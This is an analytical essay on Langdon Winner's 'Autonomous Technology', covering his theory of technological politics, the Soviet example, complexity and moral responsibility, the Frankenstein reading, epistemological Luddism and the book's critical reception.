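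Winner thinks we should ask "What governs?" as well as "Who governs?" His answer, which he calls the theory of *technological politics*, is that technical systems and their requirements order modern society more than any group of experts does. Any intelligent official with accurate information about those systems would have to make much the same decisions. A senator can see without engineering training that jobs and the electricity supply depend on maintaining the existing networks. Winner wants to redefine "technocracy" to cover this condition, which can exist without experts in charge.

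Jacques Ellul, Winner's main source, expected technical systems to keep merging until the state coordinated them all, because nothing else could plan on a national scale. Winner disagrees. He argues that the last stage before complete union would be the hardest, because by then many large organizations would have the power and motive to protect their independence. They would ask the state for money and favorable laws without giving up control of their affairs. He expects power to spread among these organizations, and he thinks they govern the state more than it governs them.

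On Winner's premises, managers who resist depending on customers and voters would also resist depending on a government ministry. But a state is also a large organization that depends on things it doesn't control, so its officials have the same motive to take over power companies as the companies have to resist. The theory predicts a struggle, and Winner gives no strong reason why the state should usually lose it.

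(He is no more impressed by the organization theorists who believed that modern technology would spread power by itself and make democracy inevitable. Had their theory existed in 1789, he remarks, the Bastille would have stormed itself.)

### Would different rulers make a difference?

Self-interest explains most of this more simply. Managers want to keep their jobs and enlarge their budgets, and owners want profits. A power company earns more when people buy more appliances and when it can build new plants. NASA's officials would have lost their positions if the agency had closed. When Winner was writing, it had just come out that the aircraft maker Lockheed had paid millions of dollars in bribes to officials in Japan and the Netherlands. He treats the bribes as one form of technological politics, but self-interest explains them better, because Lockheed would not have needed to bribe anyone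 if buying its aircraft had seemed necessary.

Winner considers the Marxist objection that his technological requirements are only the interests of the ruling class in disguise. He offers his theory as a supplement to explanations based on class or interest, but he also makes the stronger claim that whoever is in control, whatever their class or motives, will have to take about the same steps to maintain the technology. If he is right, a change of owners should make little difference. He examines the largest such change in modern history in the section "The Revolution and Its Tools."

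In *State and Revolution*, written just before the Bolsheviks took power in 1917, Lenin promised that workers would take turns running industry. He thought capitalism had already reduced administration to watching, recording and issuing receipts, tasks simple enough for anyone who could read, write and do basic arithmetic. But he also agreed with Friedrich Engels that a factory, a railway or a ship cannot run without authority and subordination. In 1918 he urged the new republic to adopt scientific management, the American engineer Frederick Taylor's system for analyzing each motion a worker makes.

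Lenin saw no conflict between high productivity and a society without hierarchy, because he believed that an enormous growth in production would eventually do away with the division of labor. Winner answers that advanced technology has done the opposite, since larger and more complex systems divide work into ever more specialized and unequal roles. In his view, no society can have both the productivity of such systems and a communal life without hierarchy. By the 1970s, he judged that the Soviet Union had succeeded remarkably in growth and military security but failed miserably to abolish classes and give workers control.

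Winner considers inherited technology one of the more important causes of this failure, though he says it would be absurd to call it the only one. The Soviet case is weaker evidence than he needs, because Lenin admired Taylor's methods and adopted them willingly. A fairer test would be a revolution whose leaders tried to organize work differently. Winner mentions that China was attempting this, but he found the results inconclusive. The Soviet experience does count against the idea that capitalist owners are the whole explanation, but it cannot rule out the interests of managers and officials, because the Soviet Union had many of both.

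Winner also raises the question of who really holds power when he discusses Galbraith. He wonders whether a corporation's specialists act only within limits that its owners quietly set, and admits that he can't settle the matter. In a later essay, *Do Artifacts have Politics?*, he grants that there is "an obvious wisdom" in looking behind technical devices to the social and economic system in which people develop and use them.

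Winner suggests one way to test his theory, which is to work out how much of the federal budget, or of consumers' yearly spending, follows the ordinary model of tools that serve chosen ends, and how much follows reverse adaptation. He says that such tests are not his present purpose. The test would be worth doing, but it would not settle the dispute with Melman or the Marxists, because they also expect powerful organizations to shape what the public buys. Comparing similar systems under different owners would be more useful. If public power companies with no shareholders promoted electricity as hard as private ones did, profit could not be the whole explanation. Researchers would still have to separate the needs of the network from the ambitions of its managers.

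### Complexity and responsibility

Melman wanted investigators to find the officials who make the decisions, and in chapter 7 Winner explains why this can be so difficult. As human knowledge grows, specialization leaves each person with a smaller share of it. The writer Arthur Koestler had called modern man an "urban barbarian" who uses taps and switches without caring how they work. Winner agrees with the description but doesn't blame people for it, since there is far too much to learn and they have to take the rest on faith. Electronics makes systems even harder to understand, because transactions that clerks once handled step by step now take place out of sight inside a machine.

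The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that nobody needed to understand the whole system. He argued that if officials change policy in small steps, and every important interest has an agency watching over it, bargaining among the agencies will produce reasonable results. Winner compares this with Adam Smith's invisible hand and asks why there could not also be a malevolent one. He points to the modern city, where one sensible improvement after another has helped to produce confusion and social ills.

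Winner then turns to the Vietnam War. In 1966 the Institute for Defense Analyses, which was advising the Pentagon, found that American bombing had no measurable direct effect on North Vietnam's ability to support the fighting in the South. Intelligence officers had carefully counted the ruined bridges and railway lines but had not connected those numbers with the enemy's ability or will to fight. This was a terrible failure, but humans could understand it, since a team of analysts explained it after some months of study. The analysts then recommended an elaborate barrier of weapons and sensors, though they expected the North Vietnamese to overcome it in time.

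On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered his army to mobilize and then tried to stop its advance in the west. The plan called for 40 army corps, each of which needed 6,010 railway cars, and every train had its place in the timetable. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him the advance could not be stopped. Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman and acknowledges her evidence that the army could in fact have stopped. He replies that this was no help to the Kaiser, who did not know enough to argue. But if Moltke was wrong, the Kaiser gave way to an expert rather than to the limits of the railway timetable, and the episode is a better example of technocracy in the old sense than of technological politics.

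Complexity also gives people excuses. Adolf Eichmann, who organized the trains that took millions of people to their deaths, pleaded at his trial in 1961 that he was a small cog in a vast system. Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers made a similar plea after the massacre of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, while his superiors said they were too far away to know what was happening. Winner observes that people could claim innocence either because they were close to the deed or because they were far from it. He concludes that in such systems "the very notion of moral agency begins to dissolve".

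Winner extends the worry to computers. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, had argued that a programmer might set up an evolving program without understanding its limits, and so would not deserve full credit or responsibility for what it did. Minsky was thinking of achievements such as playing checkers well. Winner asks what would prevent a program that nobody understood from becoming lethal, and who would be responsible if it did.

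Winner doubts, for the same reason, that ethics courses for engineers will do much good if the engineers then join organizations that undermine responsible conduct. But not every excuse is a good one, and he notes that most of the world rejected Eichmann's. His last example, "plausible deniability", also shows that people can create this kind of ignorance on purpose. Officials arrange in advance not to receive damaging information, so that they can later say truthfully that they did not know. They are responsible for that arrangement even if they know nothing about the particular crime.

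## Winner's remedies and the responses of reviewers and scholars

In the last chapter of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner proposes that people learn about technical systems by disconnecting from them. If officials can arrange not to know what their organizations do, a remedy has to start with finding out. Winner leads up to the proposal by discussing Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, because he expects critics to dismiss his whole argument as a Frankenstein story, and he asks whether they mean the book or the movie.

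### The creature Victor abandoned

In Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein brings an artificial man to life, panics and runs out of the laboratory. The creature comes to his bedside, smiles and tries to speak, and Victor runs away again. He makes no arrangements for it, and they do not meet for more than two years. By then the creature has learned to talk by listening to a family in a cottage and has taught itself to read. When it finds Victor in the Alps, it argues that he owes it a place in human society. The films added the mad scientist's assistant who steals a criminal's brain, and the monster's rampage, which ends when the townspeople kill it.

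Victor Frankenstein agrees to build the creature a female companion, which Winner describes as a technological cure for a technological problem. Partway through, Victor realizes that she will not be bound by a bargain made before she existed, and that the pair might have children. He tears her to pieces, and the creature takes revenge by killing Victor's bride.

Winner reads *Frankenstein* as a novel about things that people create "but not in a context of sufficient care". He is a little too kind to the creature when he says that it caused a young boy's death unintentionally. In Shelley's text, the creature learns that the boy is a Frankenstein, calls him its first victim and exults over the body. Neglect helps to explain the creature's revenge, but the creature also chose to take revenge. A power network can't choose, so the comparison with technology works better for Victor, the careless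 maker, than for the creature. The creature could also explain what it needed, whereas people have to investigate what a power network requires and what it is doing to its users.

Victor Frankenstein was one man and could have gone back to the laboratory, but Winner thinks a whole culture now has his problems. Seymour Melman would again have asked which people had been careless. Winner answers that carelessness is part of what technology is for. People invent a thing so that they can have it without learning again how to make it or thinking about how it works. He calls technology a "license to forget" and thinks this is the main reason people are so passive about it.

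Winner also grants that technology has brought health, mobility and comfort, and adds, "I live here too." Much of that comfort consists of being able to forget how the systems behind it work. Anyone who had to understand the waterworks before drinking a glass of water would have little time for politics. Forgetting becomes dangerous when nobody is paying attention to a system, or when only those who profit from it are.

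### Technology as legislation

Most reformers of the 1970s treated technology as a source of side effects. They tried to predict the risks, put a price on the damage, share the costs more fairly and pass suitable laws. Winner calls this the utilitarian-pluralist approach, and finds it in the ecology movement, Ralph Nader's consumer campaigns and technology assessment. He acknowledges that it had already influenced major laws, but suspects that regulators will only improve the appearance of rules that technical systems have already shaped to their own needs. An American law of 1970, for example, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects and to consider alternatives. In a note, he says that the law created a small industry of people writing environmental statements, many of them working in the spirit of public relations.

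His deeper objection is that whether people use a technology matters far more than how they use it. Herders' use of snowmobiles is evidence against this, because it mattered a great deal whether they also kept their reindeer teams, as many in Russia did.

Winner has more sympathy for a scattering of communes, free schools, food cooperatives, worker-run factories and builders of alternative technology. He calls their efforts "disjointed and feeble", but thinks they have begun to see something the regulators miss. Winner argues that technology is itself legislation, whereas the regulators see it as something that needs legislation. A statute shapes how people live by requiring some things and ruling out others, and so can a technical system. If a town puts its shops and jobs along a highway, its residents must own cars, although no law requires it. A different system would require different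 things of them, so the choice between systems is political.

He compares new technologies to institutions in an evolving constitution, which people adopt piece by piece with hardly any debate. It is as though the American founders had slept through their convention in Philadelphia in 1787. He already calls this condition "somnambulism (rather than determinism)", and the distinction matters because a sleepwalker can wake up. Winner took the idea further in his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*

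The comparison with law works well for the effects of technology, but it is a weaker guide to who should decide. A legislature passes a law in everyone's name and can repeal it by a vote, while a highway has no such authority behind it and can't be removed by the same procedure. To conclude that citizens should have a say in technologies as they do in laws, Winner must also assume that anything that greatly changes our common life should be open to common decision. That seems right for highways and dams, but religions and novels also change how people live, and few democrats would want to put them to a vote.

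### Principles for better design

Winner says that authors are expected to finish with recommendations, and that he could "fudge the matter" by supplying some. He then supplies them, half in earnest. He would look for new kinds of technology and let the people who have to live with them take part in planning, building and running them. Winner adds three rules:

1. Technologies should have a scale and structure that nonexperts can readily understand.
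2. They should be flexible, so that they do not leave a permanent and irreversible mark on people's lives.
3. People should judge them by how much dependence they create, and consider those that create more of it inferior.

Winner also proposes reviving an ancient habit of asking whether a means is appropriate to the circumstances. He thinks modern people adopt almost anything that has some narrow use and have lost the ability to say no.

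A bicycle satisfies all three rules, but many useful things do not. A personal computer is very flexible, though few owners could explain how it works. A vaccine is hard for a nonexpert to understand and is meant to leave a lasting change in the body, yet it makes people less dependent on hospitals. Winner doesn't say which rule should take priority when they conflict. The rule about dependence has the best argument, since people who rely on a system to survive are not free to change it, however flexible its design.

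Winner is convinced that measures like these point in the right direction, but he also calls them utopian. Existing technologies occupy the space and use up the resources, and people have no body of knowledge for building a different kind of technical world. The historian Lewis Mumford suggested a return to small-scale crafts, but Winner replies that the world that gave those crafts their meaning is gone. The counterculture of the 1960s tried to live differently by changing its clothes, music and drugs, but it left the technical networks alone, and Winner remarks that the result was managers wearing bell-bottoms and medallions.

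### Epistemological Luddism

The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had run the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that people could tear down or modify technology at will. Winner thinks this is almost pure fantasy and doubts that Seaborg wanted to tear anything down. But he takes up the suggestion as a method of inquiry, which he calls *epistemological Luddism*. It means taking technical systems apart, or disconnecting from them for a while, to learn what they do for and to people.

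The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. In Winner's account, they asked whether a new machine improved the product and whether it improved the work, and opposed it if either answer was no. Winner is interested less in the hardware than in the habits and relationships that have grown up around it, and he does not propose that anyone smash machines or endanger life or safety.

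In the mildest version, a group agrees to give up a device for a time. Winner expects its members to feel something like an addict's withdrawal. He wants them to record their discomforts as "prime data" before deciding whether to take the device back, and on what terms. He suggests trying this with the automobile, the television and the telephone. People trying to reform a school, factory or agency could similarly disconnect some crucial links and study the confusion that follows.

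Winner does not work through an experiment, but one could be done with cars. Two hundred suburban households could agree to leave their cars parked for a month, except in emergencies or when someone cannot walk far. For a month beforehand, they would record every trip and the reason for it. During the experiment, they would record what they did instead, what they gave up and how much time they lost.

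The households would probably find that they don't miss some of the trips. Others would turn out to be necessary only because a developer assumed everyone drives and put the supermarket five miles away. In those cases the car meets a need that cars helped to create. Still others, such as visits to an elderly parent, would matter for their own sake. The households might then ask for a bus route or a local shop, share a few cars, or go back to driving with a clearer idea of why they do it.

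The month would also be a burden on participants. If taking the bus adds ninety minutes to a commuter's day, the commuter would lose thirty hours over twenty working days. Someone on a night shift might lose wages. In a family where one parent does the shopping and takes the children to school, most of the burden would fall on that parent, even if both had agreed to take part.

The results would need careful interpretation too. The households would learn what it is like to live without cars in a suburb designed for cars, not in a town designed without them, because shops and employers would not move in thirty days. Discomfort also does not prove that a dependence is bad. A diabetic who stops taking insulin becomes very ill, which shows that insulin works. Winner partly allows for this by leaving the final judgment to the participants, but they could judge better if they also compared their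 month with life in places that have good buses or nearby shops.

In the version he considers by far the most significant, people would refuse to repair technical systems as they break down, letting "dying artifice die". This conflicts with his own rule about safety, because the systems he accuses society of propping up include water supplies, power and sewers. When a sewer fails, people who cannot afford to move suffer most, and nobody has asked for their consent. A city might reasonably let an unnecessary freeway decay, but for vital services it would be better to study the failures that happen anyway, such as the blackout of 1965.

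Winner knows that many readers will find his proposals impractical. He offers them more as an answer to a logical problem than as a call to action, since people cannot redesign what they do not understand. He hopes they will help people create a "truly political technology". The book ends with Aeschylus's Prometheus, who gave humanity fire and every craft that came from it but has no device to free himself from his chains.

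### Reviewers on control and wants

The book attracted reviewers from several fields. Victor Ferkiss, a political scientist whose work on technology Winner cites, reviewed it for the *American Political Science Review* in 1978. That year Jay Van Hook discussed the book in the *Reformed Journal* together with Egbert Schuurman's *Reflections on the Technological Society*. Emmanuel Mesthene, another writer on technological change whom Winner cites, reviewed it for the *Journal of Policy Modeling* in 1979.

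Jerome Ravetz reviewed the book favorably in *Science*. He accepted that some groups promote technology against the public interest, and that technology partly escapes efforts to control it. But he thought Winner's real subject was a subtler effect, in which the things people invented to satisfy their wants have grown so large and complex that they limit or even determine what people can conceive of wanting. This effect is close to reverse adaptation. On this reading, Winner's theory is compatible with Melman's search for the officials responsible, since both could be right about the same weapons program. But the reading leaves out technological drift. Snowmobiles caused the Skolts trouble, at least at first, by producing a result nobody had wanted rather than by changing what the Skolts wanted.

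A decade later, *Critical Review* published *Technology Out of Control*, a less friendly essay on this book, Winner's later essays and two other collections. It credits Winner with making explicit the paradox of whether people or their artifacts control social relations, but objects that his argument would apply equally to any product of human culture. The English language, for example, shapes how its speakers live, though nobody planned it. The essay argues that people are incapable of the conscious control over cultural evolution that Winner seems to want.

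The example of language shows that a lack of control is not in itself harmful. Nobody planned English, and its speakers are no worse off for that, so Winner has to show that particular technologies do harm. But language is a poor model for a highway or a power network. A highway department draws up plans, takes land and spends public money, and officials could do each of these things differently. Winner's remedies also require less control than the essay assumes. A rule favoring flexible technologies makes sense because planners will make mistakes.

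The essay then argues that the critics' real target is liberalism. On its account, people with incompatible religions and values can cooperate through a freely developing technology, whereas any attempt to agree on common values would lead to irreconcilable conflict. This is a serious difficulty for Winner, who wants communities to decide which technologies suit their way of life but says little about what happens when their members disagree. But free development can also force people to adopt one way of life, as the poorer herders of Utsjoki discovered.

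### Is "autonomy" the wrong word?

Some philosophers rejected the vocabulary of autonomy altogether. In *The autonomy of technology*, Pitt (1987) argued against Jacques Ellul that speaking of technology's autonomy commits one to a fundamentally wrong approach to the subject. The objection applies less to Winner, who tests each claim about autonomy separately and had already made Ellul's law of technical growth conditional, though a vivid label can do harm even when its author defines it carefully.

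Pitt later criticized Winner in a book, and other philosophers of technology took sides. *Reductionist Philosophy of Technology*, a hostile review of Pitt's book, calls Winner brilliant and complains that Pitt's choice of criteria denigrates work like Winner's. *Organic Necessity* is more sympathetic to Pitt and agrees that philosophers of technology should take up the full range of philosophical questions, including those about knowledge. But it accepts "a kind of autonomy of technology", which Pitt denies.

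### Social choices and technical consequences

By the 1990s many historians and sociologists were studying how social groups shape technologies, and had become suspicious of any theory in which technology shapes society. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg recalls that a wave of technological determinism swept the humanities and social sciences after the Second World War, with some writers praising technology for making people modern and others blaming it for a cultural crisis. Scholars have since largely abandoned this view for one that allows different cultures to receive technology differently. According to the blurb for *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection of essays from MIT, historians who have looked closely at where technologies come from generally regard them as social products that democracies can control.

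Winner can accept most of this, since he rejected determinism himself and his remedies would be pointless if democratic control were impossible. But he replied in the 1980 essay that a device may owe its design entirely to social choices and still restrict what people can do once they have built their towns and jobs around it. If only the social setting mattered, he said, technical things would not matter at all. He returned to the argument in 1993 in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, which criticizes social constructivism, the school that explains technologies by the groups that shape them. He complained that constructivists paid little attention to what technologies then do to people, especially those who had no part in shaping them.

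In the MIT collection, Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, argued that people can shape a young technological system fairly easily, but that the system increasingly shapes them as it grows larger and more complex. He called this technological momentum. It supports Winner's account of large systems but makes the loss of control depend on a system's age and size. In the same collection, the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that "determinism" should refer only to claims that technology develops by fixed laws and forces social change. He excluded theories about unintended consequences because they leave room for chance and choice. By that standard, technological drift is not determinism, as Winner had said.

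Other scholars have used the book to study why people believe they have no choice. Dotson (2015) extends Winner's analysis of the political implications of technological determinism to "permissionless innovation", a slogan popular with Silicon Valley libertarians, who think people should be free to introduce new technologies without asking first. Dotson treats such ideas as habits of thought that support technocratic government. Unlike Winner's sleepwalkers, the libertarians have considered whether society should decide in advance and have concluded that it should not. Winner's comparison with the sleeping founders fits the people who live with the results better than it fits the innovators.

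The critic Evgeny Morozov recommended Winner's book on the website Five Books, praising it for taking technology seriously as a political phenomenon rather than as a collection of gadgets or something magical.

Winner himself later had doubts about his remedies. In *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (1986) reconsidered the appropriate technology movement, whose solar collectors and windmills had come close to his design principles. He found that many of its members had expected better devices to spread on their own merits and had avoided asking who controlled the direction of technical and economic development. A community that had learned from an experiment in disconnection would face the same problem, since it might know exactly what it wanted to change about its power supply and still have to overcome the power company's opposition.
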